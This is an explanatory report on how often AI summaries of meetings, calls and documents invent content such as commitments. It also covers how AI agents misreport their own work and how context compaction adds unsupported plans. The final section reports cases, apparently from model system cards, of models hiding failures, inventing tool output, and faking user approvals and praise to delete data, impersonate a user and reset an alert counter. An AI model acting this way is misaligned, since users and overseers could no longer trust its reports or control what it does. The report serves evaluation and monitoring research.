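Checking a summary in small pieces doesn't always help. For novels of 64,000 tokens, the researchers also divided each summary into segments of about 75 characters and passed it only if every segment passed. With this method, DeepSeek-v3 caught 86% of the flawed summaries, up from 38%, but the share of faithful summaries it passed fell from 98% to 16%. GPT-5.2 gained six percentage points on flawed summaries and lost only two on faithful ones. The formula for errors in a summary also applies to a judge's false alarms, which explains the difference. If a judge wrongly rejects 5%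 of sound segments, a faithful summary of 20 segments passes only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Claim-by-claim checking therefore needs a judge that very rarely rejects a sound claim.

Combining judges involves a similar trade-off. In *LongNovel*, a majority vote among three models did no better on the longest texts than the best single model. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, took two verdicts from GPT-4.1 and counted a summary as hallucinated if either verdict flagged it. That rule catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. Two independent judges that each wrongly flag 10% of faithful summaries would together wrongly flag 19%.

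Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text, without consulting a source. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, studied these for situations where no trusted source is available. One such method, semantic entropy, asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the entropy is:

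SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is high when the sampled answers disagree and zero when they all mean the same thing. For 99% of the hallucinated financial summaries in the study, all the answers fell into one group, so the method gave no warning. It would also miss a summariser that turns "may" into "will" every time, because the answers would agree with each other. With GPT-5.4, the method separated hallucinated from faithful summaries no better than chance.

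Another internal signal is attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) calculates how much of a model's attention falls on the source while it writes a medical summary, and flags sentences where the share is low. "Friday" might well pass this test, since the model took the word from the transcript. *AgenticSum* also uses an entailment check, which directly tests whether the source supports the sentence.

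### The standard decides the count

Two careful checkers can read the same summary and report very different error rates because they follow different rules. *LongNovel* gives its annotators lenient rules that accept "tone smoothing", "reasonable inference", simplified motives and broad descriptions of events. In one example, a character says that an enemy army is stuck in the snow and will be at its keenest in spring. The summary reports that the enemy leader "is expected to march south" in the spring. Nobody in the passage announces such a plan, but under the rules it is a reasonable inference. *LongNovel* also scores each summary from 0 to 5 and treats a score of 3 or more as free of hallucination.

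Piya and Beheshti use a much stricter rule. Their prompt accepts a statement only if the source makes it explicitly and unambiguously, and rejects anything that requires inference or medical knowledge. In their example, a clinical note reports that a scan raises the possibility of a benign tumour and that pathology results are pending. The summary states that the pathology is a benign tumour, and the detector flags this as inflated certainty. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a slightly less strict prompt that allows paraphrase and trivial entailment but tells the judge to reject a sentence when in doubt.

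The financial judge from Pawar and colleagues sorts errors into ten categories: entity swaps, numerical errors, flipped negations, confused timing, invented causes, unsupported inferences, invented details, merged claims, omitted qualifiers and over-generalisations. Omitting a qualifier makes a tentative claim definite, and this category covers most overstated commitments. To provoke this error, the researchers had a model write financial texts full of phrases such as "subject to regulatory approval", where changing "may acquire" to "will acquire" would alter the meaning. "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday" would fall into at least two categories, since it omits a qualifier and merges separate remarks.

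The table applies the three sets of rules to five claims that a summary of Dana's call might contain. The verdicts are interpretations of the published rules, not output from the systems.

| Claim in the summary | *LongNovel* rules | *AgenticSum* rules | Financial judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The quote is about ten per cent over Omar's budget." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Lena will send the usage figures." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
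| "Omar needs the usage figures for his presentation." | Pass, as a reasonable inference | Fail | Fail, as an unsupported inference |
| "Dana will look at pricing if legal agrees." | Probably pass, as tone smoothing | Fail | Fail, as an omitted qualifier |
| "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday." | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Claim-level rate** | **20%** | **60%** | **60%** |

The fourth claim is a borderline case under the *LongNovel* rules, which elsewhere treat a change in an action's intensity as an error. Some evaluators use a middle category for such cases. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a model judge labels each part of a clinical summary as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An overstated commitment could reasonably be labeled partially supported, but whoever calculates the rate still has to decide whether that label counts as an error.

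Lenient rules make sense for fiction, where readers constantly infer what characters intend. They are dangerous for a record of promises, because a fabricated commitment is often an intention inferred from context. But if a checker applies the strict rules literally, even the faithful summary of that exchange would fail, because B never said that he or she would revise the proposal and the summary has to infer it. A standard for commitments should probably allow inference about what words such as "it" and "OK" refer to, but not about how firmly someone agreed.

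### Scoring a commitment part by part

A checker can apply such a standard by comparing the owner, action, deadline, condition and firmness separately. For Dana's remark, the comparison looks like this:

| Part | In the call | In the summary | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Dana | Dana | Yes |
| Action | Look at pricing | Send revised pricing | No |
| Deadline | None | Friday | No |
| Condition | If legal agrees | None | No |
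| Firmness | Tentative | Firm | No |

The summary gets one of the five parts right. "Dana will look at pricing if legal agrees" would get four right, a high score for a sentence that turns a tentative offer into a promise. Reporting the parts separately is more informative than averaging them. Anyone who wants a single count of faithful commitments could count only those in which all five parts match.

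To score a whole summary, the checker also has to pair the commitments it reports with those in the source. Precision P is the share of reported commitments that have a match in the source, and recall R is the share of the source's commitments that the summary reports. A common way to combine them is:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Dana's call contains two commitments, a tentative one from Dana and a firm one from Lena, but the summary reports only one. If the checker accepts "send revised pricing" as a match for "look at pricing" because both are about Dana and pricing, precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.67. If all five parts must match, F1 is zero. A benchmark that pairs tasks by general meaning could therefore give a respectable score to a summary whose only commitment is false.

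Published benchmarks cover parts of this scheme. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has AI agents build software that extracts a structured record from customer calls, and scores the software on 50 synthetic calls. A quarter of the score is an F1 for next steps. To compute it, a model matches the software's list to the correct one by meaning. Porada and colleagues score task owners. *Beyond Downstream QA* comes closest to covering firmness. Its prompt tells a model to extract items such as commitments, separate what people stated explicitly from what they "discussed but not finalized", and break each item into who, what, when, why and where.

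*MeetBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for meeting assistants, scores broader qualities such as factual accuracy and completeness. After calibration, its model judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78, but that doesn't show whether the judge would detect that a summary had left the "if" out of a conditional commitment. A benchmark that scores all five parts of a commitment may not exist yet.

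### When most reported commitments are genuine

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms if the error it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's summaries report 1,000 commitments, of which 30 are invented. A detector catches 80% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 24 true alarms and 97 false ones, so only about one alarm in five is correct, and it misses six invented commitments. In general, if a share π of commitments is invented, and the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of its alarms that are correct is:

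πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

The detector in this example is still useful. Someone who checks its 121 alarms against the transcripts will find 24 invented commitments without checking all 1,000. Among the 879 it didn't flag, fewer than 1% are invented. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2.5%.

Benchmarks can overstate how often a detector's alarms would be correct when hallucinations are rare, because they often contain as many flawed texts as faithful ones. The published figures for *HALT-RAG* imply that half of its test summaries were hallucinated and that it wrongly flagged about 34% of the faithful ones. On that test, 71% of its alarms were correct. If only 3% of summaries were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

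False alarms also distort any estimate of how common fabrication is. In the example, the detector flags 12.1% of commitments, four times the true rate. If q is the share it flags, and its error rates are known, a correction gives the true share:

π = (q − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.121 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.03

The corrected figure is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The company would estimate that 5.7% of commitments were invented if it assumed a false-alarm rate of 8%, but 0.1% if it assumed 12%. A detector's error rates on someone else's benchmark are therefore a poor basis for the correction. The company would need people to check a sample of its own summaries, including commitments that the detector did not flag.

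## How often do summaries of meetings, calls and documents invent things?

No published study seems to measure how often AI summaries contain fabricated commitments. Researchers have measured errors in general, finding rates from under 1% to about 16% in summaries of council meetings, bank calls, customer support and written articles. Much of the variation comes from what each study counts, whether wrong facts, flawed summaries or corrections by users.

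### Four chatbots and three councils

The journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team of researchers compared four chatbots for the Columbia Journalism Review in *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). They gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcripts and minutes of local-government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. Three prompts asked for a short summary (about 200 words) and three for a long one (about 500). Each chatbot ran each prompt five times, which makes 120 summaries per meeting. The team compared these with human-written summaries.

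The short summaries contained almost no hallucinations, and every chatbot except Gemini outperformed the human writers. The long summaries contained more hallucinations and only about half of the facts in the human versions. The human summaries took three to four hours each, while the chatbots took about a minute.

ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable of the four, with fewer than 1% of its facts wrong or hallucinated. If 1% of facts were wrong and errors were independent, about a third of 40-fact summaries would contain at least one mistake.

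One of the prompts was about which items the council had approved or denied, but CJR doesn't report a separate result for approvals. Summaries would probably be more accurate about these than about promises in a sales call, because a council votes and its minutes record the outcome explicitly, whereas Dana only said that she "might be able to look at pricing".

### Calls at a bank

*AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises conversations more like Dana's. They are calls and meetings between customers and wealth-management advisers at the British bank NatWest, and the system summarises about 12,000 a month for more than 300 advisers. The developers first deployed it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

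Each summary covers six themes. One of them, "Actions", holds the client's requests and the commitments the adviser made in response, and the summary has to emphasise the two most important actions. That requirement suits an annual review better than a brief call, but 82% of the calls lasted 15 minutes or less. In a pilot with ten advisers, short conversations led to worse summaries and more hallucinations. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how little information such calls contain, and the system now skips transcripts of fewer than 50 words and calls under three minutes. They didn't test whether the template also contributed, as the experiments with required fields suggest it might have.

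Twenty-two advisers rated more than 150 summaries for precision, completeness and clarity, and gave 85% of them the top rating. The developers also tracked what advisers changed in over 300 summaries during two weeks of normal use. Advisers left 89% unchanged, made minor edits to 8.5%, corrected a few words in 1.5%, and rewrote sentences with key information in 1%. At 12,000 conversations a month, about 120 summaries would need that last kind of rewrite.

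Edits show only the errors that an adviser noticed and chose to fix. An adviser may leave a summary unedited because they checked every line and found nothing wrong, or because they never read it. The developers turned to edits because advisers hadn't consistently given feedback on each summary during the pilot.

The third evaluation tested the system's own hallucination detector. People had labelled 6 of 76 items, about 8%, as hallucinated. The detector caught all six and raised one false alarm. This is weak evidence for both the summariser and the detector. The paper doesn't explain how the developers chose the items, so the 8% may not reflect normal use. A detector that catches only 61% of hallucinations would still catch six out of six about one time in twenty. The paper also reports a factual consistency rate of 94% without explaining how the developers calculated it.

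None of these results separates "Actions" from the other five themes. An example summary in the paper shows why a separate result would be useful. According to its main text, the agent "noted a request" to raise a customer's credit card limit, but its list of actions reads "Agent to submit request for increasing credit card limit." The agent may have noted the request without promising to submit it, and only the call could show whether that happened.

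### A question about fake commitments

Among published work, an Airbnb paper comes closest to measuring fabricated commitments. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes notes on customer-support cases as they unfold. The system uses Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that Airbnb trained further on its own cases and on corrections by its support staff. GPT-4o then judges each summary by answering yes-or-no questions. One question, labelled "fake commitment", is whether the summary correctly interprets any promise the support worker made.

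Wu and colleagues publish only an average over three questions, which cover the customer's issue, the worker's commitments and the worker's other actions. The average was 0.996 on 1,200 cases. At most 1.2% of the summaries (three times 0.4%) therefore misreported a promise, which would be the rate if every failure were on the commitment question. The rate per promise could be higher, because nobody promised anything in some of the cases.

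That limit depends on the judge's accuracy. In a separate comparison on 522 cases, the judge caught 73% of the notes that an expert auditor considered untruthful, and 41% of the notes it flagged were untruthful by the auditor's assessment. Human reviewers caught 46%. Combined with the judge's accuracy of 93.5%, these figures imply that the auditor found something untruthful in about 5% of the notes, roughly four times the limit derived from the judge's average. By the same calculation, about 2.6% of the notes left out a promise the worker had made. The auditor may have counted errors that the three questions don't cover, such as wrong amounts, but the true ceiling for false promises could well be nearer 5% than 1%.

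In Spanish, the system also more often missed the solutions that workers offered. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of verb forms. They give the example of "enviaré" (I will send), a promise, and "enviaría" (I would send), a conditional offer, which differ only in their endings.

A tool that interprets calls instead of recording them had a higher error rate. Cresta sells software that uses one-sentence claims to answer questions about contact-centre conversations, such as why a customer chose a plan. For *FECT*, its researchers had experts check 410 such claims against synthetic conversations, and the experts rejected 65, or about 16%. The researchers report a very similar share in their customers' real use.

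Those 410 claims are all clear cases, because the researchers removed any that reasonable people could disagree about. Before they wrote a guideline, agreement between two annotators was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. The guideline raised it to 0.58, and removing the ambiguous claims raised it to 0.82. Many of the disputed claims were about a customer's feelings or reasons. Whether Dana meant to commit herself is a similar question, so a benchmark of only clear cases would probably leave her remark out.

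### Do people take better notes?

Airbnb also had annotators compare the model's notes and its employees' own notes with the original conversations. The scores for truthfulness were:

| Language | Model's notes | Employees' notes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.917 | 0.801 |
| French | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Spanish | 0.904 | 0.775 |

*Truthfulness as judged by human annotators, from Wu and colleagues. Higher is better.*

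On average, the employees' notes fell 0.20 short of a perfect score, compared with 0.10 for the model's. Some of that gap may not be error, because an employee can write down something learned from a colleague or a booking record, and an annotator who sees only the conversation would have to mark it as unsupported.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reaches the opposite result for written documents. Human summaries scored higher on factuality than those of five models, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. But the four automatic checkers looked for support in external sources, so they measured whether the summaries were true, not whether they were faithful to the document. When the researchers allowed only the document as evidence, the human summaries of science news fell below the models' average, though those in the other collections did not. The science writers had probably added background,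 as in the plain-language medical summaries.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the human writers worked under very different conditions. CJR's writers spent hours on each summary and beat the chatbots on the long ones. Airbnb's support staff wrote notes while handling cases and did worse than the model. Most salespeople's call notes are probably closer to those of Airbnb's staff. Gupta and colleagues collected 200 notes that NatWest's advisers had typed by hand and found them highly inconsistent.

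### Why news articles are a poor guide to meetings

The best-known public figures come from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection and runs a leaderboard of language models. In late 2025 it replaced its original test of 1,000 articles with one of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The prompt tells each model to use only the passage and not to infer anything, but allows it to decline. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding refusals.

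Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. False alarms by the detector could account for much of a rate as low as 3.3%.

The finding that hallucination rates depend on the source material is likely to hold longer than the ranking of models. Rates were much higher on the new articles than on the old ones. Models hallucinated more on technical passages, such as a manual for an electronic device, than on simple ones, and rates generally rose with length. So a model's score on short news stories doesn't even predict its own score on longer articles.

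Meetings are harder to summarise than news articles because nobody has written the events up yet, and one agreement can be spread across several speakers and resumed half an hour later. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025) point out that methods that work for news and short dialogues do badly on meetings for this reason. Transcripts can also mislabel speakers, which they warn may complicate action items. An outsider can check a news summary, but what a meeting summary should contain depends on the organisation, so they asked seven Microsoft employees to assess summaries of their own meetings.

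Length isn't the only problem, since short calls produced more hallucinations than long ones at NatWest. Cutting a long conversation into pieces doesn't reliably help either. Asthana and colleagues expect fewer hallucinations when software divides a transcript by topic. Wu and colleagues tried blocks of a fixed length, and truthfulness fell from 0.996 to 0.976 with 500-word blocks and to 0.964 with 200-word blocks. The share of failed answers was six and nine times as high, respectively. This may be partly because a fixed block can end between an offer and its condition, but the researchers didn't examine the cause.

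### Invented quotations

An invented quotation, like a fabricated commitment, attributes words to a named person who never said them. The best-known recent case is *The Future of Truth*, a book by Steven Rosenbaum about AI and truth. A week after it came out in May 2026, the New York Times reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. According to that report, reprinted by the Miami Herald, Rosenbaum at first acknowledged "a handful" of improperly attributed or synthetic quotations. That October, in the Fortune essay *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he put the number that failed scrutiny at 26. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it.

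Rosenbaum told the Times that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing. In his essay, he lists organising research, summarising documents and refining language. He writes that the false quotations arose during editing, when AI "fixed" some of them, so by his account the errors came from rewriting rather than summarising. A model that polishes a paragraph may also reword the quotations in it and leave the quotation marks in place.

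The 26 can't be turned into an error rate either, because the number of quotations that AI handled is unknown. But the case shows how such errors get past careful readers. The book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that dead links and false reference numbers were easy to spot, while some of the errors that read smoothly survived. An invented commitment such as "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday" also reads smoothly, and it is harder to check than a quotation, whose exact words either appear in the source or don't.

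### What the rates imply about commitments

The published rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other or averaged:

| Study | Material | System | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | Council meetings, 30 summaries of each | ChatGPT-4o | A wrong or hallucinated fact | Under 1% of facts |
| Gupta and colleagues | Bank calls, over 300 summaries | NatWest's summariser | An adviser rewrote key information | 1% of summaries |
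| Wu and colleagues | 522 support cases | Airbnb's summariser | An expert found the note untruthful | About 5% of notes |
| *FECT* | 410 claims about synthetic calls | Cresta's analysis tool | Experts couldn't verify part of the claim | 16% of claims |
| Vectara | Over 7,700 articles | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro | The detector's score was below 0.5 | 3.3% and 13.6% of summaries |

*The figure for Airbnb follows from the judge's published accuracy, precision and recall.*

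Researchers' lists of error types don't separate out commitments. Pawar and colleagues use ten categories for errors in financial summaries, including one for dropped qualifiers but none for promises or approvals. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) has a category called circumstantial inference, for details that the circumstances suggest but nobody stated. An invented promise could belong there, along with many harmless inferences. *Empty Commitments* (2026) does count promises, but they are ones that AI agents make in their own replies without the means to keep them. Those promises appear in the record, unlike the ones a summary invents.

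A general error rate limits how many summaries can contain a fabricated commitment. If about 5% of Airbnb's notes contain something untruthful, at most about 5% can contain a fabricated commitment, provided the auditor counted inferred promises as errors. The share of commitments that are false is much less certain. Suppose a batch of summaries makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them commitments, and 20 of the 1,000 are wrong. If errors are spread evenly, 2% of the commitments are false, but the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

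The error rate for commitments may well differ from the rate for other claims. A commitment has more parts to get wrong than most claims, and a template may require one where none exists. But people often state real commitments clearly and repeat them at the end of a call, which should make them easier to summarise. In the Microsoft study by Khairy and colleagues, fabricated or over-specified action items and overstated decisions made up about a quarter of the faulty answers. If the same were true of Airbnb's untruthful notes, about one note in 80 would contain an error of this kind. This is a rough guess, because it combines notes on support cases with answers about meetings from a study designed to find weak spots.

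A company can get a better figure from its own records. If people compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the transcripts and find no fabricated commitment, the true rate is probably below 1%, since at a rate of 1%, about 95% of such samples would contain at least one.

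## What happens when an AI agent summarises its own work and instructions?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to run code or search files. When it finishes, it writes its user a self-report, an account of what it did. During a long task, the software that runs the agent may also replace the early part of its record of the task with a summary, which the agent then works from. Either text can contain an approval or a result that isn't in the original record. A person can check a self-report before acting on it, but an agent usually acts on a summary straight away.

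### Failures that the self-report leaves out

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models disclose failures when they summarise programming work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests and risks published with the model, describes the method. The testers give the model a transcript of a coding session that went partly wrong, as if the model had done the work itself. In some transcripts, tests are failing or a requested feature is missing, and in others the agent made a design decision that nobody approved. A final message asks for a summary of the work, sometimes with praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!", but never asks whether anything went wrong. The score is the share of summaries that don't mention the failure.

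Opus 4.8 left the failure out 3.7% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from the month before, did so 27.6% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. That doesn't match the rates for Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, but it does match the 65.2% given for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to the card. The guide gives a rate of 4.6% for Fable 5.

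These rates measure omissions, so a summary can fail the test even if every sentence in it is faithful to the transcript. The unapproved design decision comes closest to a fabricated approval, because a reader who sees the design described without comment will probably assume that someone approved it.

The rates are also likely to be higher than in everyday work, because Anthropic chose transcripts from earlier training runs in which the original model had misled the user in its summary. On the other hand, the transcripts are shorter than real sessions with similar failures, and the model being tested didn't do the work it has to describe. Anthropic expects the ranking of models, though not necessarily the percentages, to hold in real use.

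Anthropic also searched its later models' training records for plainly false self-reports. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, describes an automated classifier that flags a training episode (one attempt at a task) if the final report contradicts what the model did. On tasks that the oldest models in the comparison had also attempted, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so 0.18% isn't the rate for its newest model.

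Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 65.2% on the summary test and 0.46% in training. The summary test includes only sessions with a failure that the model should disclose, while the training figure covers all episodes, including those where nothing went wrong. The training classifier also counts only clear contradictions, not omissions. As an invented example, suppose that one training episode in 50 ends in a failure and the model hides 65% of those failures. About 1.3% of all episodes would then end with a misleading report. If a third of those reports contained an outright falsehood, the classifier would flag about 0.4% of all episodes. The two published rates could therefore describe much the same behaviour, and neither measures how often a customer receives a false report.

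A self-report can also describe work that never took place. Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that asked them to run code, read a file or query a database when they had no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 invented the output in 13% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 5%. These were hard prompts, chosen because Opus 4.6 had hallucinated on them. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings as a researcher includes two similar cases from real work. In one, the model told its user that it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't. In the other, it concluded that it had found a security problem from a test it never ran.

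A direct question often gets a better answer than a request for a summary. In another of Anthropic's tests, models solved problems in a system where they might come across leaked answers. Even when told to report any leak it saw, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of such episodes. When asked about it in a follow-up message, the Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. Instructions that described using leaked answers as cheating made all of them less likely to mention it in their final explanation.

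### When a tool returns only part of the answer

Anthropic's figures compare models, but how a tool fails may matter more than which model uses it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested this by deliberately breaking tools. Its agents had eight tools, including a database and a file system, and 30 multi-step tasks. The researchers introduced nine types of fault, and every task had another route to the right answer.

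The agents recovered and answered correctly in 19% to 68% of the runs with faults, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% of runs, they confidently stated a specific result they had never obtained. After outright denials, agents mostly admitted that they had failed, but faults that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs.

A model given partial data can fill in the rest, much as the summariser of Dana's call turned a few remarks about pricing into a promise. The invented answer is also harder to spot because some of its details are real. These rates apply only to runs in which the researchers had broken something, so they don't measure how often agents fabricate when their tools work.

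### Approvals that the user never gave

The most direct evidence of invented approvals comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 inside the company. An automated system searches for unwanted behaviour in records of the model's ordinary work and tests. Anthropic describes several of the cases the system found.

In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free computing capacity needed for an experiment. It supplied a quotation, attributed to the user, that began "Bypass limit for deletes please" and asked for care in deleting the right things. The user had never written those words. Anthropic's account also mentions an approval message that the user did send, but doesn't explain what it covered, so the model may have exaggerated a real approval rather than invented one.

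In another case, Fable 5.1 clearly exaggerated a user's instruction. The user had told it to "post" a code review. The model then sent a second agent a message in the user's name, stating that the user had personally written the review and its comments. The user had written neither. An automatic check blocked the command. The user had approved posting the review, but the model's version covered much more, just as the summary of Dana's call turned "look at pricing" into "send revised pricing".

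In a third case, Fable 5.1 had to count how many alerts in a row had received no response from a human. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic classes this as erratic but more or less harmless. The invented praise didn't include approval for anything, but Fable 5.1 counted it as a human response, so the counter no longer showed how many alerts had gone unanswered. A business that relied on such a counter to decide when to call someone would call late or not at all.

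Anthropic puts the quotation and the exaggerated instruction in a group of behaviours that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) it monitored. The invented praise belongs to a group that appeared in fewer than 0.001%. Each group also includes behaviour unrelated to approvals, so invented approvals must be rarer still as a share of completions. However, these figures include only detected cases, and most completions don't mention an approval. If, for example, one completion in 1,000 reported an approval and one in 20,000 invented one, only 0.005% of completions would contain an invented approval, but 5% of reported approvals would be invented.

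A false approval in meeting minutes has an effect only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and people may have days to notice the mistake. When an agent invents an approval for its own next step, the program that made the error also acts on it. Whether the model internally represented the approval as false is a separate question, and answering it depends partly on evidence from inside the model.

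### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests. Each call must include everything the model needs, which at first is the whole record of user messages, model replies and tool results. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its reasoning gets worse as the input grows. Compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the agent can continue a long task.

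Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, set out the procedure for a common type of system. When the text passes a set size, the software divides it into four parts. P is the original instructions, which it keeps word for word. Mₜ₋₁ is the summary from the previous compaction, if there was one. Hₜ is everything that has happened since then, except for the latest step, Rₜ, which the software also keeps word for word. A language model called the compressor then writes a new summary:

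Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

The agent continues from a shorter text, in which the symbol ⊕ means that one part follows another:

Xₜ = P ⊕ Mₜ ⊕ Rₜ

Suppose Dana's company asks an agent to prepare Omar's renewal, and after 20 steps Dana adds, "Don't send him anything until legal agrees." Her message is part of Hₜ. After compaction, the agent can use it only if Mₜ includes it. At the next compaction, the compressor receives Mₜ but not her message, so it can't restore the condition if the first summary left it out. If Mₜ includes "Next step: send Omar the revised pricing", the agent has no direct way to tell whether Dana asked for that or the compressor added it.

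### Plans that appear only in the summary

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts used by agent systems, 21 of which call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The prompt in OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, requires sections for decisions, open to-dos and pending user requests. A compressor that has to fill in "Open TODOs" is in the same position as a meeting assistant that has to fill in "Action items".

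Min and Chen tested what OpenClaw's compressor writes in its summaries, using 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as messaging and notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna acted as both agent and compressor. They ran each task three times, which produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. A separate model, Jev, judged whether each entry contained information from a tool's output or from the previous summary.

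| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as names and codes | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

*Entries without a source in OpenClaw's summaries, from Min and Chen.*

The percentages in the last two rows are only upper limits on the rate of fabrication. Min and Chen didn't count the user's original instructions as a source, because the agent can still see them after compaction, so an entry that correctly repeats what the user asked for can count as having no source. Jev also tends to reject entries that do have a source. When Min and Chen checked accuracy separately, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones.

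Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. But each summary had about four of them, whether it was the first or a later one, because the compressor mostly wrote new ones each time. Correcting a single summary therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

Min and Chen then looked at the 44 runs that failed. Nine came from a task with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in a summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted a tool's output, and four were supported.

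In 15 of the 29 cases, the summary had changed the meaning of the task. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded a to-do to send Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones Leslie hadn't asked for. In another five cases, the summary included a made-up commitment, an instruction to report a result that the task didn't call for, and the agent submitted that result as an answer. The agent could still see the user's original instructions throughout.

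The summaries did not necessarily cause these failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a task can fail after compaction even if compaction played no part. Every summary had about four unsupported decisions and to-dos, so many of the successful runs must have had them too. On a different set of AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 23.2% of the time with compaction and 15.9% without it, so most of the failures might well have happened anyway. The 35 runs also came from only ten task scenarios, and language models traced the failures by following written rules. When Min and Chen counted each combination of scenario and failure pattern once, 15 of 19 followed a summary entry.

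A fabricated commitment in a summary can raise the risk of failure without guaranteeing it. In one example, a user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation answer to "no". Its summary instead recorded a decision to omit meditation. The agent deleted the line in two of three runs, but succeeded in the third despite having the same entry in its summary.

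### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, deletes unsupported entries before the agent sees them. After the compressor writes its summary as usual, the software splits it into entries and searches Hₜ for passages related to each one. Jev receives all the entries and passages together and gives each entry a probability that some of its information came from a tool or from the previous summary. The software deletes entries below 0.5 and leaves the rest exactly as the compressor wrote them. It repeats this at every compaction because new unsupported entries keep appearing.

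Min and Chen tested the method with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. Their main measure was the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark and model | No compaction | Ordinary compaction | Source-Judged Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
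| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

*Tasks solved in all three runs, from Min and Chen.*

The method improved on ordinary compaction in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The smallest gain is weak evidence, because OfficeBench has only 95 tasks and the average success rate in that setting fell by one point. The largest gains came on harder tasks. The judge removed 13% to 21% of the entries and cost less than $2 per 1,000 tasks. The agent and compressor together used slightly less text than before. But in three of the four settings, results were worse when the compressor judged its own entries than when there was no judge.

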